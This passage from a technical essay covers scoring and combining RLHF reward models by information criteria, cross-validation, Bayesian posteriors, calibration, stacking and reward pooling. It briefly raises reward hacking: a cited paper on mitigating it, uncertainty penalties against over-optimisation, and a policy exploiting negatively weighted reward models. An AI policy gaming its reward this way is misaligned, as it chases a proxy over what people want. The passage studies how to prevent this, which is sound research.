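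For comparison $i$, let $\Delta_i(\theta)=r_\theta(x_i,y^w_i)-r_\theta(x_i,y^l_i)$ be the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response when the network has weights $\theta$. The probability of the observed choice is $\sigma(\Delta_i(\theta))$. Averaging it over the posterior gives the posterior predictive probability, and the general form of the criterion in Neil and Sitison becomes

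$$\mathrm{PPIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma(\Delta_i(\theta))\big]+2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I).$$

The averaging makes uncertain predictions more moderate. A gap of exactly 3 gives a probability of 95%. If the posterior is split evenly between gaps of 0 and 6, the mean gap is still 3, but the average probability is only 75%.

The two matrices in the penalty are easy to write down if the reward is linear in its parameters, as it is when only the last layer of the network is adjustable. Let $g$ be the difference between the two responses' features, $p$ the predicted probability that people prefer the first response, and $q$ the true probability. The comparison then contributes

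$$p(1-p)\,gg^{\mathsf T}\ \text{to } J \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big[q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\big]\,gg^{\mathsf T}\ \text{to } I.$$

These contributions are equal when $p=q$, so the trace equals the number of parameters, $k$, if the predicted probabilities are right everywhere. If the model instead predicts 95% for comparisons on which people split 75 to 25, the factor is 0.05 in $J$ but 0.23 in $I$. The penalty for parameters that depend on such comparisons should then be almost five times what the parameter count suggests. A Bradley–Terry model is therefore correctly specified only if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice.

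### Why counting parameters fails

The parameter count is useless as a penalty when the whole network is trained. On 50,000 comparisons, −2 times the total log score is about 69,000 for a coin flip and zero for perfect prediction, so a model can improve on a coin flip by at most about 69,000 points. The penalty $2k$ for a network of 70 million parameters is 140 million. The reward models in Aouad and colleagues' experiments range from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the penalties for the smallest and largest differ by 6.8 billion. The smallest candidate would get all the weight regardless of the data, although larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

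Going back to the trace does not solve the problem, because it requires inverting $J$, and with far more parameters than comparisons, the data leave most directions in parameter space undetermined. Watanabe (2010) explains in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* why more data would not be enough either. He calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the information matrix is positive definite, meaning that the data constrain every direction. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

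Watanabe's example is a small network with three hidden units that computes $\sum_h a_h\tanh(b_h\cdot x)$, fitted to data from a network with one. With $a_2=a_3=0$, it can reproduce the true network exactly, whatever the values of $b_2$ and $b_3$. The best parameters therefore form a continuous set instead of a single point. The curvature along this set is zero, so $J$ has no inverse. The large-sample argument for the penalty also fails, because it assumes that the fitted parameters differ from a single best point by a small, roughly normal error. In singular models, the AIC does not match the average error on new data even in the limit of infinite data.

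### What WAIC replaces

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) keeps the first term of the PPIC but measures the penalty directly from the posterior. On the same scale,

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\big]+2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_i)\big].$$

The variance is small when all plausible parameter values assign almost the same log score to a comparison. Directions in parameter space that change no predictions add nothing to the penalty. In a regular model that contains the truth, the sum of the variances tends to $k$ on average, so the penalty is again $2k$.

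Watanabe proved that WAIC is equivalent in large samples to leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation using a model fitted to all the others. Per observation, the difference between the two shrinks as $1/N^2$. The network's expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest loss it could achieve by an amount that shrinks only as $\lambda/N$, where $\lambda$ depends on the geometry of the set of best parameters. For a regular model that has $k$ parameters and contains the true distribution, $\lambda=k/2$.

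He also proved that the excess loss estimated by cross-validation and the excess loss on new data add up to approximately $2\lambda/N$, regardless of which sample is drawn. If chance makes a model look better than it should in cross-validation, its actual performance is worse than average by about the same amount. Computing the cross-validation loss exactly does not remove this error.

WAIC still needs independent observations, a bounded set of parameters and an accurate posterior. It also requires that, near the optimum, parameter values whose predictions differ from the best ones have a higher average loss, by an amount at least proportional to the mean squared difference in log probability. This condition holds if the model is regular or contains the truth, but only in some cases if the model is singular and the truth lies outside it. A reward network is singular, and human choices are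 unlikely to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the theory gives no general guarantee here.

In practice, noisy labels can also make WAIC unreliable. Suppose that three posterior draws put the reward gap at 1, 2 and 3. If the annotator agrees with the model, the variance of the log score is 0.02. If the annotator disagrees, the gaps are −1, −2 and −3, and the variance is 0.75. In *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015), Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry conclude from simulations that WAIC is unreliable if the variance for any observation exceeds 0.4. A single surprising label can therefore cast doubt on the total, and preference data contain many such labels. Vehtari and colleagues also show that WAIC's penalty can be much too small when priors are weak, and they prefer an approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation.

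### A held-out log score

Developers can score reward models with the least compute by setting aside some comparisons before training and computing each candidate's average log score on them afterwards. They only need to run the finished networks, without a posterior, a parameter count, a fully optimised fit or a candidate that contains the true model. The method works equally well for networks of different sizes and architectures.

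All candidates predict the same comparisons, so the standard error of the difference between two candidates' mean log scores is the standard deviation of their per-comparison differences divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. If the standard deviation is 0.3, then 10,000 independent comparisons give a standard error of 0.003, which is a tenth of the improvement in validation loss that Gao and colleagues obtained by going from 2,000 to 8,000 training comparisons.

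Holding out comparisons to score a reward model leaves fewer for training, but the loss is slight. If the best attainable gold reward grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found, training on 90,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 lowers that reward by about half a percent.

The PPIC is unnecessary when there is a large, properly separated held-out set, which measures directly what the PPIC only estimates. The physicists had only a few hundred configurations, and holding some out would have increased the error in their energy estimate. The closest equivalent in reward modelling is having a few hundred judgements from scarce experts.

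A held-out set loses its value if developers also use it to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep. Those choices fit the model to the held-out comparisons, so its score overstates its fit, and more so the more settings the developers have tried. Developers need a separate set of comparisons for these decisions.

### Cross-validation

When comparisons are too scarce to set some aside, $K$-fold cross-validation uses all of them for both training and scoring. Developers divide the data into $K$ parts, often ten, and score each part with a network trained on the others. Each network trains on slightly less data than the final one, which makes the scores a little too low, but Vehtari and colleagues consider this bias typically small compared with the estimate's variance when $K$ is at least 10.

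$K$-fold cross-validation requires $K$ training runs per candidate, so comparing five candidates with the data split into ten parts takes 50 runs. The resulting score describes the training procedure rather than one particular network. If developers then retrain on all the data, the new network's random seed and data order differ from those of the networks they scored.

Exact leave-one-out cross-validation would need a training run for every comparison. Statisticians avoid this by reusing draws from the posterior for the full data. Removing comparison $i$ from the data means dividing each draw's probability by the likelihood of that comparison, so draw $\theta_s$ gets the importance weight $1/\sigma(\Delta_i(\theta_s))$. With $S$ draws, the estimated probability of the comparison left out is

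$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})\approx\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{\sigma(\Delta_i(\theta_s))}\right]^{-1}.$$

A few draws can dominate this average. The importance weight is 1.007 for a draw with a gap of 5 in favour of the preferred response, but 149 for a draw with the same gap in favour of the rejected response. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values from that distribution. The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is. If $\hat k$ is above about 0.7, the estimate for that observation is unreliable, and the usual advice is to refit the model without the observation.

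*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) compares computing times for models of 105 sets of protein data. Exact leave-one-out cross-validation for all of them would have taken 125 days and ten-fold cross-validation about five days, while PSIS took less than a minute, although $\hat k$ exceeded 0.7 for several observations. For larger data sets, *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) combines leave-one-out scores from an approximate posterior with subsampling. "M-open" means that the true process is outside the candidate set.

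These savings would be smaller for reward models. In the protein example, fitting one model to one gene took about nine minutes and also produced the posterior draws. Ordinary reward-model training produces one set of weights and no posterior, so obtaining the draws takes the most compute.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, repeated each computation 100 times on 37 combinations of models and data. They found that the total PSIS estimate can be trusted only if every $\hat k$ diagnostic is below 0.7. A data set with tens of thousands of noisy labels will often fail this test. Sampling from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors takes one additional run, and it was accurate in more of their experiments than PSIS. Even refitting the model for each part of the data could give the wrong answer, for example when one observation was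 an outlier, but their new error estimate flagged these cases.

### A posterior for part of the network

PSIS, WAIC and the PPIC all require a posterior, which is easiest to obtain for the last layer alone. With the rest of the network frozen, the reward is a weighted sum of a few thousand features, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes a logistic regression on feature differences. If these differences vary in every direction, the model is regular and the PPIC's correction applies.

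However, the correction then covers only the last layer's adaptation to the data. If developers have trained the whole network on the same comparisons, the features have adapted to them too, and the criterion will be too favourable. Developers could fit the last layer to comparisons that the rest of the network has not seen, but they could instead use those comparisons as a held-out set.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies low-rank adaptation (LoRA) further into the network. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds a trainable correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

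After ordinary training, they apply a Laplace approximation, which treats the logarithm of the posterior as quadratic around its peak. This makes the posterior a normal distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma=(H+\lambda_0\mathbb{1})^{-1},$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the total log loss at the fitted weights and $\lambda_0$ is the precision of a normal prior centred on zero. Treating the network as linear near the fitted weights then gives each reward a normal distribution with variance

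$$\Lambda(x,y)=g(x,y)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,g(x,y),$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter's weights. The training comparisons reduce the variance only in the directions they provide information about. A response whose reward depends on other directions keeps most of the prior's uncertainty, which is why the variance tends to be larger for unfamiliar responses.

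Yang and colleagues used this variance to penalise uncertain responses, subtracting a multiple of either $\Lambda$ or its square root from the reward. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 12,500 responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and applied best-of-n, up to a KL distance of about 8.4 nats.

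With the unpenalised reward model, the gold reward began to fall at large KL distances. Both penalties improved the gold reward considerably and performed about equally well, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at smaller distances. An unpenalised ensemble of reward models with different random seeds also did much better than the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further. The paper's conclusion also reports a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

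These experiments support the variance as a warning about individual responses. They do not test whether a criterion computed from the same posterior would rank reward models correctly. Still, the posterior provides what the PPIC needs. If the gap between two responses has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a standard approximation to the posterior predictive probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

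A mean gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 3 gives about 80% instead of 95%. The variance $s^2$ has to be computed from the difference between the two gradients, because adding the two responses' separate variances would overstate it whenever the errors in their rewards tend to have the same sign.

The prior also makes the PPIC's penalty computable. If the probabilities are well calibrated and $h_1,h_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of $H$, the trace becomes

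$$\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)\approx\sum_a\frac{h_a}{h_a+\lambda_0}.$$

Each direction counts as a fraction of a parameter, close to one if the data determine it well and close to zero if they don't. The total depends on $\lambda_0$, so the weights depend on the choice of prior, a dependence the lattice criteria were meant to avoid. The adapter is still singular, because replacing $B$ with $BC$ and $A$ with $C^{-1}A$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $C$. Watanabe lists reduced-rank regression, which has the same structure, among the singular models. The prior makes the curvature matrix invertible but does not make the posterior normal. The approximation also assumes that training reached the posterior's peak, which early stopping prevents.

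Another way to obtain a posterior is to learn it during training, which avoids a separate step afterwards. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) make both the features and the last-layer weights random and learn their approximate distributions.

In a compute-intensive example, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) sampled weights around a trained 9-billion-parameter reward model by adding noise to gradient steps on 74,508 comparisons, then used the draws to measure how each training pair affects the model's biases. Posterior sampling is therefore feasible at this scale. However, WAIC in its usual form needs draws from the ordinary posterior, and these draws come from the neighbourhood of one solution and from a posterior that gives each comparison only a small fraction of its usual influence.

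### Accuracy, log score and scale

Developers often report a reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher reward. Accuracy ignores how large the reward gap is. Suppose that three models each get 80 out of 100 comparisons right:

| Model | Predicted probability for its favoured response | Accuracy | Average log score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
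| A | 80% every time | 80% | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| B | 99% every time | 80% | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| C | 95% on 60 comparisons (57 right), 57.5% on 40 (23 right) | 80% | −0.39 | −0.39 |

Model B loses 4.6 points on each of its 20 errors, so it scores worse than a coin flip, which gets −0.69. Its only fault is its scale, since its reward gaps are 3.3 times as large as model A's and dividing its rewards by 3.3 makes the two models identical. Model C is better than both, and rescaling them can't close the difference, because model C's reward gaps distinguish clear cases from doubtful ones. Weights based on accuracy would treat all three models alike, while weights based on raw log scores would penalise model B for its scale, which is easy to correct.

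Developers should therefore calibrate each candidate before comparing scores. The simplest method, temperature scaling, multiplies all of a model's rewards by one positive number. Developers choose the number that maximises the log score on comparisons outside the training set. If they use the same comparisons for the final score, each candidate gains a similar small advantage from its one fitted number, so the advantages largely cancel. A single factor can't correct a model that is overconfident about one kind of response and underconfident about another, so the log score will still rightly penalise such a model.

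Reward models tend towards overconfidence because the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair always falls as the reward gap widens. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) changes the loss so that it has a minimum at a finite gap. The model reads $n$ example comparisons together with the new pair and predicts a distribution over the preference probability, and the loss penalises departures from a uniform distribution. With a penalty strength of 1, the mean prediction that minimises the loss on a training pair is 67% after one example and 94% after 16. The model had a lower calibration error than an AI judge on moral dilemmas in which the researchers varied the mix of preferences shown in the examples. Such a penalty would reduce the need for rescaling, but developers would still have to check calibration on their own data.

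The log score is one of several sound choices. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call a score proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true distribution. They favour the log score partly because it is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. With just two possible outcomes, however, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so this argument does not rule out alternatives such as the squared error of the probability. The better reasons for using the log score here are that reward models already train on it and that the lattice method derives its weights from it. Its drawback is that it penalises confident errors heavily. One mislabelled comparison with a reward gap of 10 adds about as much loss as 14 comparisons predicted at 50%.

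### Separating prompts and annotators

A held-out comparison tests a reward model on new data only to the extent that its prompt, responses and annotator are absent from the training set. Developers often ask annotators to rank several responses to a prompt, and ranking four responses gives six comparisons. If a random split puts four of these in the training set and two in the test set, the network has usually been trained on every response in the test comparisons. Large networks can memorise these responses, so the split favours candidates that memorise well. All comparisons for a prompt and its near-copies should go on the same side of the split.

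Annotators cause a similar problem. If one person consistently prefers short answers and labels comparisons in both the training and held-out sets, a model can score better by learning that person's taste. Splitting by prompt is enough if the model is only meant to predict how the same annotators would judge new prompts, but testing how well it predicts new people's judgements requires holding out annotators as well.

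Holding out both prompts and annotators leaves many comparisons unused. If annotators and prompts are evenly mixed and developers hold out a tenth of each, only 1% of the comparisons have both a new prompt and a new annotator. Another 81% can go into training, and the remaining 18% belong to neither set. Cross-validation over several such splits recovers some of the lost data.

Grouping also reduces the information in the test set. With groups of $m$ comparisons and a correlation $\rho$ between the score differences within a group, the variance of the average is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent comparisons. If 500 annotators judge 20 comparisons each and $\rho=0.1$, the factor is 2.9, so 10,000 comparisons give about as precise an average as 3,400 independent ones. Developers can allow for this by averaging the score differences within each group and computing the standard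 error from the group averages.

The same dependence undermines the estimates that require less computation. The PPIC, WAIC and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation all treat comparisons as independent given the parameters, and leaving out one comparison while keeping five others from the same ranking hardly tests the model. Leaving out a whole group at a time is a better test, but Vehtari and Bockting note that importance sampling often fails then, because removing many observations at once changes the posterior too much. The remaining options for grouped preference data are a held-out set or $K$-fold cross-validation, with each group kept whole when the data are split.

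Finally, the comparisons need checking. Wang and colleagues found that in 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs in a public preference data set, their processing had cut off the text before the end of the prompt, leaving the preferred and rejected responses identical. Every reward model gives each response in such a pair a 50% probability of being preferred. These pairs do not change the ranking of the candidates, but they bring the average scores closer together and make the test set look larger than it is.

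## Turning scores into weights and weights into one reward

Suppose that three calibrated reward models, A, B and C, have average log losses of 0.560, 0.562 and 0.600 on the same held-out comparisons. The lattice formula exponentiates each model's total log score, so a model's lead is the average difference multiplied by the number of comparisons. With 500 comparisons, A leads B by 1 nat and C by 20 nats. If the priors are equal, A gets a weight of

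$$w_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}+e^{-20}}\approx 0.73,$$

B gets a weight of 0.27 and C gets a weight near zero. With 5,000 comparisons and the same averages, A leads B by 10 nats and A's weight rises above 0.9999, although the models are the same.

The lead behind this near-certainty is within the noise. Suppose the difference between A's and B's log scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across comparisons. Over 5,000 independent comparisons, the total difference has a standard error of $0.3\sqrt{5000}$, or about 21 nats, which is twice the lead. The chance that B is really the better model is about one in three. Even if A and B were equally good, one of them would get more than 95% of the weight in about nine out of ten test sets of this size. At the same average lead per comparison, it would take about 90,000 comparisons for the lead to reach two standard errors.

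The formula gives the probability that each candidate generated the data, assuming that one of them did. In this example, the data contradict that assumption. If A had generated the labels, the ratio of B's probability to A's for the observed choice would average exactly 1, because B's probabilities for the two possible choices sum to one. The logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its average would be roughly $-0.3^2/2$, or −0.045. B should therefore trail A by about 0.045 per comparison, but it trails by only 0.002, with a standard error of 0.004, so chance can't explain the discrepancy. The same argument rules out B as the source of the labels, and C predicts worse than either.

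### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Statisticians distinguish three settings, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, define roughly as follows:

- **M-closed:** one of the candidates is the true model, though nobody knows which.
- **M-complete:** the true model exists outside the candidate set, and analysts use the candidates because they are easier to compute or explain.
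- **M-open:** analysts know that the true model is not in the set, and they can't write it down because it is too difficult or they lack the time or expertise.

Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) point out in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that the boundary between M-complete and M-open varies. In *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, Le and Clarke (2016) reserve "M-open" for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. On their definition, proofs that a method converges to the best prediction apply only to M-complete problems, because the convergence is defined in terms of a true distribution.

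Bayesian model averaging belongs to the M-closed setting. Its software typically gives every candidate the same prior probability, on the idea that the true model is among them, according to Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*. Outside that setting, averaging eventually turns into selection. For two fixed models with equal priors, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights is

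$$\log\frac{w_A}{w_B}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_A(y_i)}{p_B(y_i)}\approx N\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_B)-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_A)\big]+\text{noise}.$$

The main term grows in proportion to $N$ and the noise only as $\sqrt N$, so unless the two divergences are exactly equal, all the weight ends up on the model closest to the truth in KL divergence. This is the right outcome if the true model is in the set, since its divergence is zero. If it isn't, the weight still goes to the closest candidate, even if a mixture of several would be much closer to the truth.

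Weights based on the PPIC, WAIC or held-out scores concentrate in the same way, because they have the same exponential form. Replacing one criterion with another improves the scores but doesn't stop the weights from concentrating.

### Allowing for sampling error

Yao and colleagues use the name Pseudo-BMA, after Bayesian model averaging (BMA), for exponential weights based on leave-one-out log scores. Their improved version, Pseudo-BMA+, accounts for how the scores would vary between samples of comparisons. It uses the Bayesian bootstrap, which imitates new samples by randomly changing how much each comparison counts.

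For each of $B$ repetitions, the analyst draws random proportions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_N$ that are positive and sum to one, with every such combination equally likely. If $\ell_{ij}$ is model $j$'s log score on comparison $i$, the weights are

$$w_j^{(b)}=\frac{\exp\big(N\sum_i\alpha_i^{(b)}\ell_{ij}\big)}{\sum_l\exp\big(N\sum_i\alpha_i^{(b)}\ell_{il}\big)},\qquad w_j=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_j^{(b)}.$$

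All models share the same random proportions within a repetition, which preserves the correlation between the models' scores. When comparisons are grouped, for instance by annotator, the analyst should draw one proportion per group.

In the example with 5,000 comparisons, A's lead averages 10 nats across repetitions, with a standard deviation of 21. In most repetitions nearly all the weight goes to one model, but the average weights are about 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. With 500 comparisons, the average weights are about 0.56 and 0.44. These averages roughly match the probability that each model is the better one.

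Yao and colleagues also give a shortcut that avoids the bootstrap by subtracting half the standard error of each model's total score from that score before exponentiating. It would hardly help here, because A and B have similar standard errors, so the corrections nearly cancel and A keeps almost all the weight. The relevant uncertainty is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which the shortcut doesn't use.

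Pseudo-BMA+ still concentrates the weight on one model, but it takes more data to do so. With 90,000 comparisons and the same averages, A would get about 98% of the weight. By then A is almost certainly the better single model, but a mixture might still predict better than A alone.

### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights jointly, by scoring the combined forecast. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that model $j$ gave to the observed choice in comparison $i$, with that comparison left out of its training. The weights solve

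$$\max_{w}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j\,p_{ij},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

The calculation needs only the table of probabilities $p_{ij}$, with one row per comparison and one column per model. The objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one, and a standard optimiser finds it quickly. Writing the weights as $w_j=e^{u_j}/\sum_l e^{u_l}$ keeps them positive and makes them sum to one, so the optimiser can adjust the $u_j$ freely. Yao and colleagues start the search from the Pseudo-BMA+ weights.

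At the solution, every model with a positive weight satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_l w_l\,p_{il}}=1,$$

and for a model with zero weight the left-hand side is at most 1. A model thus earns weight by giving high probabilities to choices that the rest of the mixture predicts poorly. Suppose one model gives the observed choice a probability of 0.8 on coding prompts and 0.4 on medical ones, while another does the reverse. If the two topics are equally common, each model has an average log score of −0.57. An equal mixture gives 0.6 every time and scores −0.51.

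For A and B, the standard deviation of their differences is enough for an approximate answer. If B has weight $w$, the mixture's average log score exceeds A's by about

$$-0.002\,w+\tfrac12(0.3)^2\,w(1-w).$$

This is largest at $w=0.48$, where the mixture's log loss is about 0.550. Mixing A and B reduces the loss by about 0.010, five times the difference between A's loss and B's. With exponential weights, nearly all of this gain is lost because almost all the weight goes to A. C gets a positive weight only if the difference between its log scores and the mixture's has a standard deviation of more than about 0.32.

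Stacking weights have sampling error too. The standard error of B's weight is about 0.05 with 5,000 comparisons and about 0.15 with 500. But log loss changes so slowly near the optimum that an error of 0.15 raises it by only about 0.001. Equal weights on A and B would do almost as well as the optimal ones.

Le and Clarke proved that, under regularity conditions, the leave-one-out score of a weighted combination converges to its expected score on new data. Zulj and colleagues studied stacked point predictions from Bayesian linear and logistic regressions and derived an "oracle" property, meaning that as the sample grows, the loss with the estimated weights approaches the lowest loss that any weights could achieve. This is relevant to reward models because a Bradley–Terry model with fixed features is a logistic regression. The guarantee holds for new data from the same source, and only relative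 to other combinations of the same candidates.

### How stacking performs

Yao and colleagues first tested the methods on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The candidates were eight normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 to 8, so none was correct. They used sample sizes from 3 to 200, repeated the experiment 500 times and evaluated each forecast on 200 new observations. Bayesian model averaging converged on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking had a better log score than Bayesian model averaging except at extremely small sample sizes.

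The candidate with mean 3 has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the truth. The best mixture puts a weight of about 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4, which reduces the divergence to about 0.01.

In a second experiment, the outcome depended weakly on 15 variables, and each of 15 regressions used only one of them. Yao and colleagues ran it 100 times at sample sizes from 5 to 200. Stacking had the best log score of seven methods, even in small samples, and Pseudo-BMA+ beat plain Pseudo-BMA. In another version, the $k$-th regression used the first $k$ variables, so the largest regression was the correct model. With enough data, almost all methods gave it full weight. The exceptions were Bayesian model averaging and model selection by marginal likelihood, which did badly because of the priors on the regression coefficients. Stacking was unstable in this version when the sample was extremely small, and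 the leave-one-out scores were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter.

Their example closest to preference data concerns 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, each of which either switched to a safe well or did not. Yao and colleagues combined eight logistic regressions. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model, 0.09 to a plain logistic regression that was a special case of it, and a negligible weight to the most complicated candidate. At short distances, the flexible model predicted that households would become less likely to switch as the distance to the safe well increased. Yao and colleagues consider this decline a flaw and link it to the tendency of such curves to fluctuate at the edge of the data. Adding the plain model made the decline less steep.

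In a published comment on the paper, Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide objected to relying on the log score. They used 50 observations for which the true curve was a flat line. About half lay exactly at the origin, and the rest were noisy. When they fitted polynomials of up to degree 30, stacking produced a wiggly curve, though less wiggly than the one from Bayesian model averaging. A method that reduces the influence of the data on the fit came much closer to the flat line, and stacking caught up with it only at about 80 observations. Grünwald and de Heide explain that a forecast can get a good log score by mixing many bad curves whose combined spread resembles the data. They used only runs in which the leave-one-out diagnostics looked good, which may have introduced some bias, but selecting a single model by its leave-one-out score gave similar results.

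This objection applies to reward models because a developer optimises a policy against the combined reward and does not directly use the forecast probabilities. A mixture can predict choices well by averaging the candidate models' probabilities, even if averaging their rewards ranks responses poorly.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, tested stacking on statistical models written as programs by a 32-billion-parameter language model. They requested 250 programs per task and kept those that ran correctly. The tasks were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, floods and wildfires, with 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Their objective also penalised moving away from the Bayesian weights, and they replaced the exact leave-one-out scores with a computable lower bound.

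| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log score, Bayesian | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight but did not improve the predictions. Bhide and colleagues think the wider spread better represents uncertainty about the model, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown it is the correct uncertainty. The two programs sharing the weight probably made almost the same flood predictions, since their scores were identical to three decimal places. If so, we can learn little from the spread about uncertainty in that task. With ten test counties, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, and stacking can't produce a large one if the candidates all fail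 in the same way.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging rewards

Stacking averages forecast probabilities, which statisticians call a linear pool. The proposal to optimise a policy against $R=\sum_j w_jr_j$ averages rewards instead, and the two give different answers. Suppose one model puts response $a$ ahead of response $b$ by 4 points and another puts it behind by 1 point. With equal weights, the average probability that people prefer $a$ is

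$$\tfrac12\sigma(4)+\tfrac12\sigma(-1)=\tfrac12(0.98+0.27)\approx0.63.$$

The average reward difference is 1.5, which gives $\sigma(1.5)\approx0.82$.

In general, no single reward function reproduces a linear pool. Suppose the two models also disagree by the same amounts about $b$ and a third response $c$. The pool gives a 63% chance that people prefer $a$ to $b$, and the same for $b$ over $c$. A Bradley–Terry reward function with these probabilities would have to give $a$ a 74% chance against $c$. The pool, however, gives

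$$\tfrac12\sigma(8)+\tfrac12\sigma(-2)\approx0.56.$$

With three models, the pooled preferences can form a cycle. If one model strongly favours the order $abc$, another $bca$ and the third $cab$, an equally weighted pool gives a probability of about two thirds to each of $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$.

To use the linear pool, a developer can choose a reference response $y_0$ for each prompt and reward the policy with the pooled probability that its response beats $y_0$. This gives one number per response, but the ranking of responses may depend on the choice of $y_0$.

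Averaging rewards always produces a valid Bradley–Terry model. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is model $j$'s reward for the preferred response minus its reward for the rejected one, the combined odds of the observed choice are

$$\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}=e^{\sum_j w_j\Delta_{ij}}=\prod_j\left(\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right)^{w_j}.$$

When the weights sum to one, this is a weighted geometric mean of the candidates' odds, known as a logarithmic pool. The right weights for it minimise the log loss of the averaged reward:

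$$\min_w\ -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\Delta_{ij}\Big).$$

This is a logistic regression with no intercept and one coefficient per reward model. It is convex, takes seconds to fit and measures the predictive fit of the function the policy will be trained on. Stacking weights may be far from optimal here because they maximise the score of a different forecast. As with the scores, the comparisons used for fitting must not appear in the reward models' training data.

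Which pool predicts better depends on the reason for the disagreement. In the example with differences of +4 and −1, the log losses are:

| Pool | Probability of $a$ | Loss if people prefer $a$ | Loss if people prefer $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

The logarithmic pool does better if people prefer $a$ in more than about 73% of such cases. If one of the two models is wrong about this kind of prompt and nobody knows which, the linear pool's less extreme prediction is appropriate. If both models estimate the same reward with independent errors, averaging the rewards cancels part of the errors. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, for example, no linear mixture of the candidate normal distributions matches the true distribution exactly, but a logarithmic pool with a weight of 0.6 on mean 3 and 0.4 on mean 4 gives exactly that distribution,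 a normal with mean 3.4 and variance 1. Yao and colleagues suggest that combinations other than linear mixtures could bring gains.

The regression weights need not sum to one. Le and Clarke give an example in which the outcome depends on two unrelated variables and each of two regressions uses only one of them. Forcing the weights to sum to one gives each model a weight of one half, and the prediction is half the size it should be. Reward models could behave similarly if one mainly captured accuracy and another tone. Doubling all the weights has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty $\lambda$, so a developer can rescale the weights to sum to one and adjust $\lambda$ to match.

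Le and Clarke allow negative weights because they widen the range of possible predictions. Negative weights could also, in principle, remove a shared bias. If one model's reward is quality plus length and another's is quality plus twice the length, then twice the first reward minus the second leaves only quality. This works only as long as the two biases keep the same proportion. If the proportion changes for the unusual responses that optimisation produces, the policy gains reward wherever the negatively weighted model gives low scores. Requiring non-negative weights avoids this but gives up some predictive fit.

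### Near-copies in the candidate set

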